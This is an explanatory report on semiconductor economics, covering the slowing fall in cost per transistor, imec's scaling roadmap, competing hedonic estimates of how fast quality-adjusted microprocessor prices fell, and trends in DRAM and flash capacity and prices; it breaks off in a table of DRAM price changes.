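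Part of the disagreement is about which costs to count. A company pays for the design and the masks once, however many chips it sells. By one estimate in Flamm, designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm in 2004 and $270 million at 14 to 16 nm in 2014. The later figure adds $2.70 to each chip if it is spread over 100 million phone chips, but $270 if it is spread over a million chips. The same node can therefore make transistors cheaper for a company that sells many chips and more expensive for one that sells few.

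Holt maintained in 2016 that Intel's cost per transistor was still on its historical trend. In Intel's index, the step from 22 to 14 nm raised the processing cost per area by 29 percent, the largest increase in the series, but it also cut the area per transistor by more than half, so the cost per transistor fell by 39 percent. Holt's claim is plausible for a company that made its own chips in enormous numbers, and it doesn't contradict what the foundries' customers were saying.

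### 2014: Intel loses its two-year rhythm

Intel shipped its first 14 nm processors in 2014, but its next node, 10 nm, was delayed until late 2019. A 39 percent fall in the cost of a transistor is equivalent to 22 percent a year if it takes two years, but 9 percent a year if it takes five. The delay alone could therefore slow the trend by more than half, even if the new node cut costs as much as the last one did.

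The foundries kept shrinking transistors when Intel stalled. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest, went from 16 nm in 2014 to 3 nm in 2022, with a new node every two years. Density estimates compiled by the website Live in the Future rise tenfold over that period, doubling every 2.4 years. The site is not an authoritative source, and its figures are for the densest circuits each node allows, but they suggest that Intel's troubles were partly specific to Intel. The same table shows density rising only 23 percent in the three years between 3 nm and 2 nm.

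### The rising price of each step

Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A new Samsung factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, so at that rate one would cost around $67 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion, with single printing machines at about $200 million. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size, but costs seem to have risen much more slowly than Rock's law predicts.

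The chip industry also needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep transistor counts growing at the same percentage rate, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020). The paper makes a rough estimate of the number of researchers by dividing chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell by about 7 percent a year, halving every ten years.

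These budgets also paid for chip designs and software, so the factor of 18 probably overstates how much harder it became to shrink a transistor, but only a very large correction would remove the trend. The industry produced the straight line on the logarithmic chart while its inputs also grew exponentially, and it could afford them because its sales kept growing.

Design costs may have kept rising. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) repeats a figure of $725 million for taking the 2 nm process from research to mass production. That seems far too low for a whole manufacturing process and is more likely the cost of designing one 2 nm chip.

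### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Evidence on transistor costs conflicts for the nodes from 28 nm to 3 nm. Milind Shah of Google presented a chart in which the cost of 100 million logic gates (small groups of transistors) is flat or rising at every node after 28 nm. According to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, transistors cost slightly more at 5 nm and 3 nm than at 28 nm. By contrast, Live in the Future divides estimated wafer prices by the number of transistors that fit on a wafer, and its cost per billion transistors falls from $2.77 at 28 nm in 2011 to $0.97 at 3 nm in 2022.

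This second calculation assumes that every transistor works and that chips reach the maximum density, and some of its prices come from IBS, the consultancy behind the disputed charts. Nvidia's B200 allows a partial check. Its dies come from TSMC's 5 nm family and hold at least 121 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with the table's figure of 171 million for 5 nm. At the table's price of $16,000 per wafer, a billion of these transistors cost at most $1.87 before yield losses, which is still a third less than at 28 nm.

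Costs therefore probably fell somewhat after 28 nm, at least before counting design costs. But the drop from $2.77 to $0.97 over eleven years is only 9 percent a year, even on assumptions that favor the newer nodes, compared with 18 percent a year from 2004 to 2011 in the same table.

The latest step looks worse. TechNode and HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* both relay reports in the Taiwanese press of about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, and a 3 nm wafer costs up to $20,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a competing report of a much smaller increase. As for density, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives a gain of 15 percent, less than the 23 percent in Live in the Future's table. Dividing the price ratio by the density ratio gives the change in cost per transistor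 from 3 nm to 2 nm:

| Increase in wafer price | If density rises 15% | If density rises 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +30% | +22% |
| 20% | +4% | −2% |
| 10% | −4% | −10% |

Even the most favorable combination is far from the 39 percent fall Intel reported at 14 nm. Whichever price is right, going from 3 nm to 2 nm does not make transistors much cheaper for the companies that buy them, and may make them more expensive.

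These prices include TSMC's profit, so its own cost per transistor could still be falling. They are also separate from the prices of processors. TSMC now raises its prices every year, according to TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), and the increases reported for 2026 also cover nodes as old as 7 nm. Customers still buy the new nodes because 2 nm transistors are faster and use less power. Apple, AMD, Google and others had booked capacity before production began.

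Density now rises so slowly partly because SRAM, the fast memory that processors keep on the same die, has barely shrunk in recent nodes. Intel's SRAM cell at 14 nm was a little over 0.05 square micrometers. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives about 0.024 for 7 nm in 2018 and describes the area as stable through 3 nm in 2023. The article is a news summary of a roadmap, so its exact numbers may be imprecise. If SRAM fills a third of a die and doesn't shrink while everything else halves, the die shrinks by a third instead of a half. SRAM then fills half of the new die, and the next node shrinks the die by only a quarter. Some companies now put memory and input/output circuits on separate dies made at older, cheaper nodes.

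### Gate-all-around transistors and imec's roadmap

In a transistor, a gate switches the current in a channel on and off. The gate used to lie flat on top of the channel, but as channels got shorter, it controlled the current less well, and some leaked underneath. From 2012 on, manufacturers used FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate around three sides. At 2 nm, TSMC has moved to gate-all-around transistors, whose channels are thin horizontal sheets that the gate surrounds completely.

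The Belgian research center imec publishes a roadmap of what may follow, and updated it in May 2026. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the two dimensions that matter for density. Chip designers build circuits from standard blocks called cells. The gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, largely determines a cell's width. Its height depends on how many metal wires run across it and how closely they are spaced. At 2 nm, six wires spaced 22 nanometers apart make a cell 132 nanometers high. (Nothing in it measures 2 nanometers.)

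TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) gives the later dimensions. "A14" stands for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nm. The last column multiplies pitch by height:

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Cell area (2 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

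Shrinking a cell to 0.31 of its area in twelve years raises density 3.2-fold, or one doubling about every seven years. At Intel's old average of one doubling every 33 months, density would have grown about 20-fold in the same time. Gate pitch hardly changes, and more than 80 percent of the 3.2-fold gain comes from shorter cells.

Much of that depends on the complementary FET, or CFET, which nobody yet manufactures. Logic circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026), imec expected the switch to CFETs to come most likely from the A7 node onward. Two months later imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put commercial use at the A5 node in 2036. That is three years later than imec's estimate from the middle of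 the year, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Mujtaba describes another imec roadmap that has A3 arriving in 2040 instead of 2038.

The laboratory results explain the caution. At a 2026 conference, imec reported that 85 percent of the lower transistors in its test devices worked, up from 45 percent. A commercial chip needs nearly all of its billions of transistors to work. TSMC has shown a CFET test circuit of about a thousand transistors. IBM is more optimistic. In June 2026 it presented a stacked 0.7 nm technology that it expects to allow at least another decade of scaling, as Chen (2026) reports in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*. IBM expects mass production to begin in about five years at the earliest.

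Stacking is already in use in a coarser form. 快科技 reports that Huawei folded the logic of its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip into layers and reached 238 million transistors per square millimeter, 53.5 percent more than before. But if that figure counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one, part of the gain comes from using more silicon, and the factory has to process every layer.

CFETs face a similar cost problem. One of imec's two ways of building them requires doing some critical steps twice, and the other requires difficult etching around very tall structures. Intel's experiments suggest that CFETs could make logic circuits 30 to 50 percent smaller. By Flamm's identity, a 30 percent reduction would lower the cost of a transistor only if the processing cost per area rose by less than 43 percent, and a 50 percent reduction only if it rose by less than 100 percent.

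## How fast have microprocessor prices fallen once quality is counted?

Buyers care how well a processor runs their programs, and each year's chips are better than the last, so list prices alone are a poor measure of whether computing has become cheaper. Suppose Intel sells chip A for $300 throughout its life, then replaces it with chip B, which also costs $300 but runs programs twice as fast. The list price hasn't changed, but $300 now buys twice as much computing, so the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by 50 percent. Economists call a price corrected for such improvements a quality-adjusted price.

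### Two kinds of price index

A matched-model index tracks the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. It never compares one model's price with another's. Chip A cost $300 until it left the market, and chip B has cost $300 since it arrived, so the index shows no change.

The method works much better if chip A stays on sale and Intel cuts its price to $150 when chip B arrives. The index then records the 50 percent fall, because the two chips' market prices reflect the difference in quality.

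Real chips can behave like the first case. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of Intel's i5-6400, which came out in 2015 at $182. Its 2017 replacement, the i5-7400, also cost $182 and had the same number of cores and power rating, but its base clock frequency was 11 percent higher. A matched-model index would count none of that improvement.

A hedonic index does compare A with B. It uses a regression on many chips to separate the value of their features from the change in price over time. A simple version is

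ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × later + error

where a sets the general price level. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip at any one time. If b is 1, a chip that is twice as fast costs twice as much. The variable "later" is 0 for prices from the first period and 1 for prices from the second, so d is the change in the logarithm of price that remains after allowing for speed. The error term covers everything else that makes one chip more expensive than another. The index changes by e^d − 1, so a d of −0.69 means a 50 percent fall.

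Chips A and B have the same price, and B is twice as fast, so d is −b × ln 2. That is a 50 percent fall in quality-adjusted price only if b is 1. If b is 2, a chip with twice the speed normally costs four times as much, so getting one for the old price counts as a 75 percent fall. Much of the dispute about processor prices is about the size of b.

### The official record

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the prices that American producers receive in its Producer Price Index. Its index for microprocessors used matched models. Flamm calculated how fast it fell:

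| Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|
| early 1995 to late 1999 | 50.5% |
| late 1999 to early 2005 | 47.8% |
| early 2005 to late 2007 | 37.7% |
| late 2007 to late 2011 | 10.8% |
| late 2011 to early 2015 | 3.0% |

At the first rate, the price of computing that cost $300 in early 1995 fell to about $11 in less than five years. At the last rate, computing that cost $300 in late 2011 still cost $272 in early 2015. The bureau stopped publishing the index after March 2015, and Flamm suspects that confidentiality was the reason.

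### Performance growth slowed too

A slower fall in prices is what one would expect if the chips themselves were improving more slowly. The standard evidence on this comes from SPEC, a non-profit organization that times processors on sets of real programs. Its integer tests include compressing video and processing computer code, and its floating-point tests include weather prediction and simulations in physics. A "speed" score measures how quickly the processor finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how much it gets done when it runs several copies at once. The slowdown that Flamm found in integer speed for Intel's desktop processors also shows up in the other three scores:

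| SPEC test | 1995–2000 | 2000–2004 | 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, speed | 58% a year | 33% | 17% |
| Floating point, speed | 64% | 34% | 25% |
| Integer, rate | 62% | 47% | about 25% |
| Floating point, rate | 72% | 40% | about 25% |

If list prices stay the same and buyers value a chip in proportion to its speed, performance growth of 58 percent a year lowers the quality-adjusted price by 37 percent a year (1/1.58 = 0.63). Growth of 17 percent lowers it by 15 percent. The benchmarks therefore suggest that quality-adjusted prices did start falling more slowly, but that 3 percent a year understates the decline after 2011.

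### The case against the official index

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that the official index no longer measured accurately how fast processor prices were falling. Their 2015 working paper, *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that prices fell 43 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, against 8 percent in the index. The version published in 2017 under the same title gives 42 percent against 6 percent for 2009 to 2013. Over four years, an annual fall of 42 percent makes computing about nine times cheaper, while an annual fall of 6 percent makes it only 22 percent cheaper.

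They attribute this to a change in how Intel set its list prices. Within a year of launch, Intel had cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. The market had moved from the case where chip A drops to $150 to the case where it stays at $300.

Byrne and colleagues don't know why this happened. Intel may have decided to earn more from older chips, or it may have kept cutting prices for large customers through private discounts while leaving its list prices unchanged. Intel doesn't publish what customers pay for each model. Either way, a matched-model index built on list prices would miss most of the fall.

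They therefore built a hedonic index from Intel's wholesale list prices for desktop processors, quoted for batches of 1,000. They measured a chip's quality as the geometric mean of its integer and floating-point speed scores from SPEC, which had scores for 177 of the chips, about half. They ran a separate regression for each pair of consecutive years so that the value of speed could change over time. They used only the prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale, because older chips may carry list prices that nobody pays, or may hardly sell at all.

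They also tried other versions, which makes it possible to see how much each choice matters. The "chip features" in this table include clock frequency, number of cores, cache memory and power rating. The figures are average yearly falls:

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, first four quarters (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
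| Chip features, first four quarters | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Chip features, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

Up to 2004, the choice of method makes little difference to the estimated fall in prices. After 2009, prices fall at least three times as fast under the preferred method as under the versions that include chip features. Restricting the sample to early prices also makes the estimated fall much faster, but mainly when the SPEC score is the only measure of quality.

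The 42 percent figure is an average of very different years. The published regression coefficients, converted to percentages, show a fall of about 64 percent from 2010 to 2011 but only 22 percent from 2012 to 2013, so the decline in the preferred index was also slowing by the end.

Byrne and colleagues' second argument needs no regression. If better chips had become so expensive to make that quality-adjusted prices were flat, new chips would have had to sell for more than the ones they replaced. But the average introductory price fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. This is good evidence that quality-adjusted prices kept falling, but weaker evidence about how fast, because part of the 11 percent may come from cheaper models joining the group of chips with SPEC scores. The average introductory price in that group fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for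 chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

They found that chips with and without scores had similar price trends. But they used matched-model indexes for this check, the method they consider unreliable after the early 2000s. When Intel hardly changes any list prices, both indexes will barely change, whatever happens to quality.

### Flamm's index

Flamm used the same kind of Intel price lists and got a very different answer. He collected prices for nearly all of Intel's desktop processors from 1996 to 2014 and ran a regression for each of 162 pairs of neighboring price lists. To account for quality, he used a long list of features instead of a benchmark score, including clock frequency, cores, cache, memory bandwidth, power rating and built-in graphics, and added a separate term for each Intel design family. He built a second index from online retailers' prices, which cover fewer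 chips but are what customers could actually pay.

| Period | Hedonic, list prices | Matched-model, list prices | Hedonic, retail prices | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 1998 – Dec. 2001 | 72% | 64% | – | 57% |
| Dec. 2001 – April 2004 | 50% | 49% | 40% | 47% |
| April 2004 – Jan. 2006 | 10% | 11% | 5% | 25% |
| Jan. 2006 – Jan. 2009 | 35% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Jan. 2009 – Nov. 2010 | 13% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
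| Nov. 2010 – July 2014 | 3.5% | 2.3% | – | 4.2% |

These are again average falls per year. (The first hedonic figure is less certain, because Intel had not published power ratings for most of its older chips. Without them, the fall is 66 percent.)

Prices fell more slowly after April 2004, when clock speeds stalled. They fell quickly again after Intel replaced its Pentium 4 design with the Core 2 Duo in 2006, but the decline then slowed to a few percent a year. Flamm concludes that the slowdown after 2010 was real.

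### Did large customers get hidden discounts?

If Intel gave growing discounts on older chips, any index that uses their list prices, including Flamm's, would understate the fall in prices. He tested for this with monthly retail prices for 163 processors from 2000 to 2010. Growing discounts should have widened the gap between list and retail prices for older chips after 2006, but the relationship between the two prices hardly changed.

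In the 2017 paper, Byrne and colleagues replied to an earlier draft of Flamm's that already included this test. They pointed out that retail prices are what small buyers pay, and that Intel could have charged small buyers the list price while giving large ones discounts. They cited a report that Intel gave the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007. In the later draft, Flamm answered that retail and wholesale prices should move together because computer makers sell their spare chips to retailers and distributors.

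The retail test is useful evidence against a large change around 2006, but its data stop in 2010, just when Intel almost stopped cutting list prices. It therefore can't show what happened from 2010 to 2013, when the two indexes differ most. Discounts from list prices would change the trend only if they grew over time.

### Is one benchmark score enough?

Flamm's main objection is that Byrne and colleagues left out features that affect the price. More cores or a larger cache can make a chip more expensive to manufacture, and some features that buyers want, such as built-in graphics, don't raise a chip's SPEC score. A regression that omits these features can wrongly attribute their effect on price to speed.

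He illustrates the problem with a simulated market in which every chip becomes $10 cheaper over time, after allowing for its features. A regression that includes all the relevant features gives the correct $10, but one that includes only the speed score gives a fall of $75. Fast chips in this market are more likely to have an expensive extra feature, so the speed-only regression overestimates the price of a unit of speed, at $4.13 instead of $4.00. When all the chips become 500 units faster, it overestimates the resulting price increase by $65 (0.13 × 500), which adds $65 to the estimated price fall.

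Two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a version of this test on real chips. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, rebuilt the disputed index for 2009 to 2013 from Intel's public data and got a fall of 45 percent a year, close to the original 42. Then they changed the measure of quality while keeping the same early prices:

| Measure of quality | Average fall per year, 2009–2013 |
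|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | 45% |
| SPEC rate score | 30% |
| Both scores and seven chip features | 9% |

The result for the rate score is surprising, because Byrne and colleagues report that using it instead of the speed score made very little difference. Sawyer and So give a good reason to expect a difference. They list three Intel chips with almost the same speed score:

| Chip | Speed score | Rate score | Cores | Price |
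|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 73 | 132 | 2 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 71 | 183 | 4 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 72 | 328 | 8 | $999 |

A regression that includes only the speed score cannot explain why the last chip costs more than eight times as much as the first.

Sawyer and So also ran the regression with every possible combination of the nine measures, 512 in all. The average fall was 14 percent a year, and the speed score alone gave the largest fall, so the 42 percent figure depends heavily on which measures are included. The 14 percent average may not be right, because the combinations reuse the same few measures, and agreement among similar methods doesn't make any of them more accurate.

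### How much is a faster chip worth?

Much of the gap comes from the coefficient b. In Byrne and colleagues' preferred regressions, b is about 1 from 2000 to 2003 and about 2.6 for most of the years after 2007. When b is 2.6, a chip that is 10 percent faster sells for 28 percent more, and doubling the speed at the same price counts as an 84 percent fall in the quality-adjusted price.

Flamm's speed scores grew by about 21 percent a year after 2005, taking the integer and floating-point tests together. With constant list prices, the yearly fall is then

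- 1 − 1/1.21 = 17 percent if b is 1
- 1 − 1/1.21^2.6 = 39 percent if b is 2.6

This calculation is rough, but it shows how the preferred index could keep falling by more than 40 percent a year while performance growth slowed, because the regression had begun to assign a much higher value to each percentage point of speed.

The high value of b may partly reflect the large premium people pay for the fastest chips. But those chips usually also have more cores and cache, and buyers are paying for those too. When the next generation makes every chip faster without adding cores, a b of 2.6 therefore overstates the improvement in quality. Flamm's objection is convincing, and 42 percent is probably much too high.

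Indexes that use many chip features can err in the opposite direction and understate quality gains. In their reply, Byrne and colleagues showed that their own regression with chip features implies no improvement in quality from 2010 to 2013, even though SPEC scores kept rising. Its measure of quality closely resembles clock frequency, which had stalled while designers made chips faster in other ways, such as by getting more work out of each clock cycle.

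Sawyer and So's nine-measure regression has a similar weakness. Its coefficient is positive for the rate score but negative for the speed score, and in three of the four pairs of years the two add up to slightly less than zero. The regression would therefore treat a new chip that was 10 percent faster on both tests, with the same cores, frequency and cache, as no better than the old one, so the 9 percent estimate is probably too low.

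This problem is worse in Flamm's index, because every design family gets its own term in the regression. When a new family first appears, its term accounts for the overall price level of its chips, so they add almost no information about how prices have changed since the previous list. By the next list they are old models, and their prices usually haven't changed. If chips A and B belong to different families, Flamm's regression misses the 50 percent fall just as a matched-model index does. This probably helps explain why his hedonic index falls only slightly faster than his matched-model index after 2010.

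He includes the family terms because, together with five chip features, they predict about 99 percent of the variation in SPEC scores, so he argues that the scores add almost nothing. That is true of differences between chips, but a price index also has to measure the gain from one family to the next, and the family terms remove much of that gain.

### A more likely figure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose a compromise for its own index. Sawyer and So always include a score from PassMark, a benchmark that uses all of a chip's cores and covers both cheap and expensive chips. For each pair of quarters, they add the features that best predict the prices of chips left out of the regression. With either of two ways of choosing these features, the index fell by an average of about 11 percent a year from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2017.

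Most of that fall came before late 2010. Their indexes imply that prices fell about 26 percent a year until then and only about 6 percent a year afterward. For 2009 to 2013, the years at the center of the dispute, the average drop was about 16 percent a year, well above the official 6 percent and far below 42 percent.

A simpler comparison gives a similar long-run figure. Adams and Sawyer report the average PassMark score of Intel's processors within fixed price ranges. For chips between $200 and $299, the average rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 11.5 percent a year. The price of a given PassMark score therefore fell by about 10 percent a year, and performance at a given price doubled about every six and a half years. Chips between $300 and $399 improved at almost exactly the same rate.

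This method doesn't require estimating b, and it isn't distorted if Intel starts selling more cheap models. But it assumes that buyers value performance in proportion to the PassMark score, and that the score means about the same thing at both dates. It also ignores lower power use and better graphics, so the true fall may have been somewhat faster. Laptop chip prices may also have fallen faster. Byrne and colleagues cite a student thesis by Liyang Sun that found yearly falls of 20 to 30 percent over the decade to 2014, with a slowdown after 2010.

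The best estimate seems to be that quality-adjusted prices for desktop processors fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent a year over the 2010s, faster at the start of the decade than later. The official index exaggerated how much the decline had slowed, but no plausible correction would show prices still falling as fast as in the late 1990s, when they fell by about half every year.

### Prices also depend on profit margins

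Even a price index that handles quality perfectly is an imperfect measure of technical progress, because changes in profit margins also move prices, as the economist Ana Aizcorbe has pointed out in work on Intel. If the cost of producing a given level of performance falls by 20 percent in a year while the ratio of price to cost rises by 10 percent, the price falls by only 12 percent (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88).

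Weaker competition may be part of the reason microprocessor prices fell more slowly after 2010. Flamm describes Intel's determined and apparently successful effort to raise its margins, partly through higher average selling prices, while its rival AMD was weak. From 2006 to 2009, Intel was responding to a strong challenge from AMD, which may have made prices fall faster.

Margins are unlikely to explain most of the long-run record, though. Adams and Sawyer cite a 2005 estimate by Aizcorbe that quality improvements contributed more to the fall in processor price indexes than changes in the prices themselves. Margins can't keep rising or falling by large percentages for decades. Growth in SPEC scores, which don't depend on prices, also slowed.

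The distinction doesn't matter to someone buying computers, because higher margins and more expensive factories both raise the price. It does matter for forecasts, because a new competitor could bring high margins back down in a few years but couldn't restore the rapid gains in clock frequency.

### Where the price record ends

The separate official index for microprocessors ends in March 2015. Byrne and colleagues' index ends in 2013, Flamm's in July 2014, and Sawyer and So's in the third quarter of 2017.

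In January 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began using the new hedonic method for desktop processors in its price indexes for integrated circuits, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018). The first estimate was that prices rose 0.7 percent over one quarter. With only 81 observations, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 11 percent to a rise of about 13 percent. Single quarters are too noisy to show much about the trend.

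The 2024 paper by Adams and Sawyer is mainly about which hedonic formula works best with so few chips, but its data also confirm that Intel's list prices had become nearly static. From early 2016 to late 2019, only about a quarter of the quarterly comparisons include any continuing chip whose price changed. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, a matched-model index shows no change, while four hedonic formulas show declines of 1.7 to 2.1 percent.

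They then simulated thousands of chips with the same price patterns as Intel's and drew small samples from them. The simple formula the government uses, with a single term for the later period, had smaller errors than the elaborate hedonic formulas in nearly every comparison. This supports the government's choice of formula, but the paper doesn't extend the price record, because it covers only four pairs of quarters, the last in 2017. The researchers picked quarters in which many chips entered and left the market, so multiplying the results by four would not give a fair yearly rate.

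The PassMark averages extend furthest, but they stop at the end of 2019 and cover only Intel's desktop processors. AI chips have a separate record of price-performance.

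## Have memory capacity and memory prices kept pace?

Memory chips once improved faster than processors. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, the capacity of a DRAM chip doubled about every 18 months. The latest doubling took about seven years. In late 2026, a gigabyte of DRAM costs around eight times as much as it did in 2024. Flash capacity has grown faster than DRAM capacity in recent years, through a method that does not require smaller cells.

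### How DRAM and flash store a bit

A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline. To write a bit, the chip sets the bitline's voltage and switches the transistor on, so that charge flows into or out of the capacitor. To read the bit, the chip switches the transistor on and measures how far the charge moves the bitline's voltage. Reading drains the capacitor, so the chip must then write the bit back. The charge also leaks away, so the chip rewrites every cell about every 32 milliseconds.

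The signal is very weak. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, put the capacitance of a cell at 6 to 7 femtofarads and that of the bitline at more than 30. The charge spreads over both, so the share of the cell's signal that reaches the amplifier at the end of the bitline is at most about

6.5 / (6.5 + 30) = 0.18

A DRAM capacitor has to hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect, so its capacitance can't shrink along with the rest of the cell. Logic transistors don't have this constraint because they only have to work as switches.

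DRAM capacitors are tall, thin cylinders whose capacitance depends on the area of their sides, π × diameter × height. If the diameter shrinks by 30 percent, the height has to grow by 43 percent (1/0.7) to keep the same area, which roughly doubles the ratio of height to diameter. Today's capacitors are about 1,000 nanometers tall, and that ratio is approaching 100 to 1. To make them, factories have to etch billions of deep, straight holes and coat the inside of each one evenly. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names the cost of this etching as a main reason why smaller DRAM cells are no longer cheaper.

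A flash cell is a single transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons. Trapped electrons change the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads the cell by testing for that voltage. Insulation surrounds the layer, so the charge stays without power. A cell can store three bits if the chip can distinguish 8 levels of charge, and four bits if it can distinguish 16. Flash can't replace DRAM because it is much slower and wears out after a limited number of writes.

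### Bits per DRAM chip since 1970

Intel's first DRAM chip, in 1970, held 1 kilobit (1,024 bits) and used three transistors per bit. The next generations held 4, 16, 64 and 256 kilobits, and the same sequence followed in megabits. More recent generations have mostly doubled capacity instead of quadrupling it.

The table uses chips that were on sale. The dates for the middle three come from Patel's 2024 article and *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). The last row is a chip that Samsung announced in 2023.

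| Capacity of one chip | Year | Doublings since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 1970 | – | – |
| 16 kilobits | 1977 | 4 | 1.8 years |
| 16 megabits | 1993 | 10 | 1.6 years |
| 16 gigabits | 2016 | 10 | 2.3 years |
| 32 gigabits | 2023 | 1 | 7 years |

Over the whole period, memory capacity doubled every 2.1 years, about the same as for processors. Samsung's announcement gives a similar average, a 500,000-fold increase in the 40 years since its first 64-kilobit chip. Capacity grew more slowly than these averages at the end of the period.

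These doubling times are approximate because they use only one chip per date. Estimates from lists that mix products with laboratory prototypes can be far off. For example, calculating from the 16-kilobit chip of 1977 to the 1-gigabit prototypes that NEC and Hitachi presented in 1995 would give a doubling time of 1.1 years.

Early DRAM density, measured in bits per unit of area, grew more slowly than capacity per chip because dies also got larger. Patel and colleagues write that density doubled every 18 months at its best and has only doubled once in the last decade. The 18-month figure probably describes capacity per chip, since Mollick's fit for DRAM density gave about 26 months. The figure for the last decade may be too pessimistic about the newest chips. In their 2026 article, Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's latest DRAM process yields about 70 percent more bits per wafer than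 the one two generations earlier. Semiconductor Engineering puts generations 1.5 to 2 years apart, so density would double every four to five years if yields were equal, which is still slow.

A change in layout could further increase the number of cells per unit area. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on memory for AI systems, describes the move from 8F² to 6F² cells and puts F at about 11.3 nanometers in the newest generation. The next step, a 4F² cell with the transistor upright under the capacitor, would give a one-time gain of 50 percent more cells in the same area. A laboratory design in *First Demonstration of Flip DRAM from Process, Architecture to System* (2026) reaches 2F² by using both sides of the silicon.

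### Flash grows upward

Flash makers reached the limits of shrinking memory cells horizontally in the mid-2010s. Flamm reports that Micron, an American memory maker, no longer planned to invest in nodes beyond 16 nm for its leading flash chips. It began stacking cells vertically instead, because that was cheaper than shrinking them further.

A factory builds a stacked chip by depositing alternating layers, etching holes through all of them, and lining each hole with material that traps charge. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer, so one round of patterning creates cells in every layer.

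Micron's 2022 flash die shows how far this separates capacity from feature size. It has 232 layers, stores three bits per cell, and holds 14.6 billion bits per square millimeter of memory array:

bits per hole = 232 × 3 = 696

holes per square millimeter = 14.6 billion / 696 ≈ 21 million

area per hole ≈ 48,000 square nanometers

A flat 4F² cell at 16 nm occupies 4 × 16² = 1,024 square nanometers. Each hole in the stacked chip needs about 47 times that area but contains 232 cells, so the stacked chip fits about five times as many cells per unit area. Flash capacity could therefore grow even as the features seen from above became larger.

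Adding layers requires more deposition and deeper holes, so doubling the layers doesn't halve the cost of a bit. DRAM makers can't copy the method directly because their capacitors already stand upright and take up most of the height. Designs for stacked DRAM cells exist, but Dayo and colleagues say their cost is unknown.

Hard disks, which store bits as magnetized spots on a spinning platter rather than in transistors, also went through steady exponential growth followed by a slowdown. Their density rose from about 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to about 100 billion in 2005, doubling every 1.9 years. This trend became known in 2005 as Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate. The next tenfold increase took roughly 15 years, or about 4.5 years per doubling.

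### DRAM prices from 1974 to 2024

For DRAM prices up to 1999, Flamm used a matched-model index built from the average worldwide sales prices that the consulting firm Dataquest collected each quarter for each size of chip. For later years, he used the Bank of Korea's index of export contract prices in dollars. Korean companies make most of the world's DRAM. Matched models work better for DRAM than for Intel's processors, because old and new DRAM chips sell side by side and their prices change constantly.

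| Period | Source | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | worldwide sales prices | −45.5% |
| 1980–1985 | worldwide sales prices | −43.5% |
| 1985–1990 | worldwide sales prices | −24.7% |
| 1990–1995 | worldwide sales prices | −17.4% |
| 1995–1999 | worldwide sales prices | −46.4% |
| 1999–2005 | Korean export prices | −28.9% |
| 2005–2011 | Korean export prices | −37.9% |
| 2011–2016 | Korean export prices | +2.3% |

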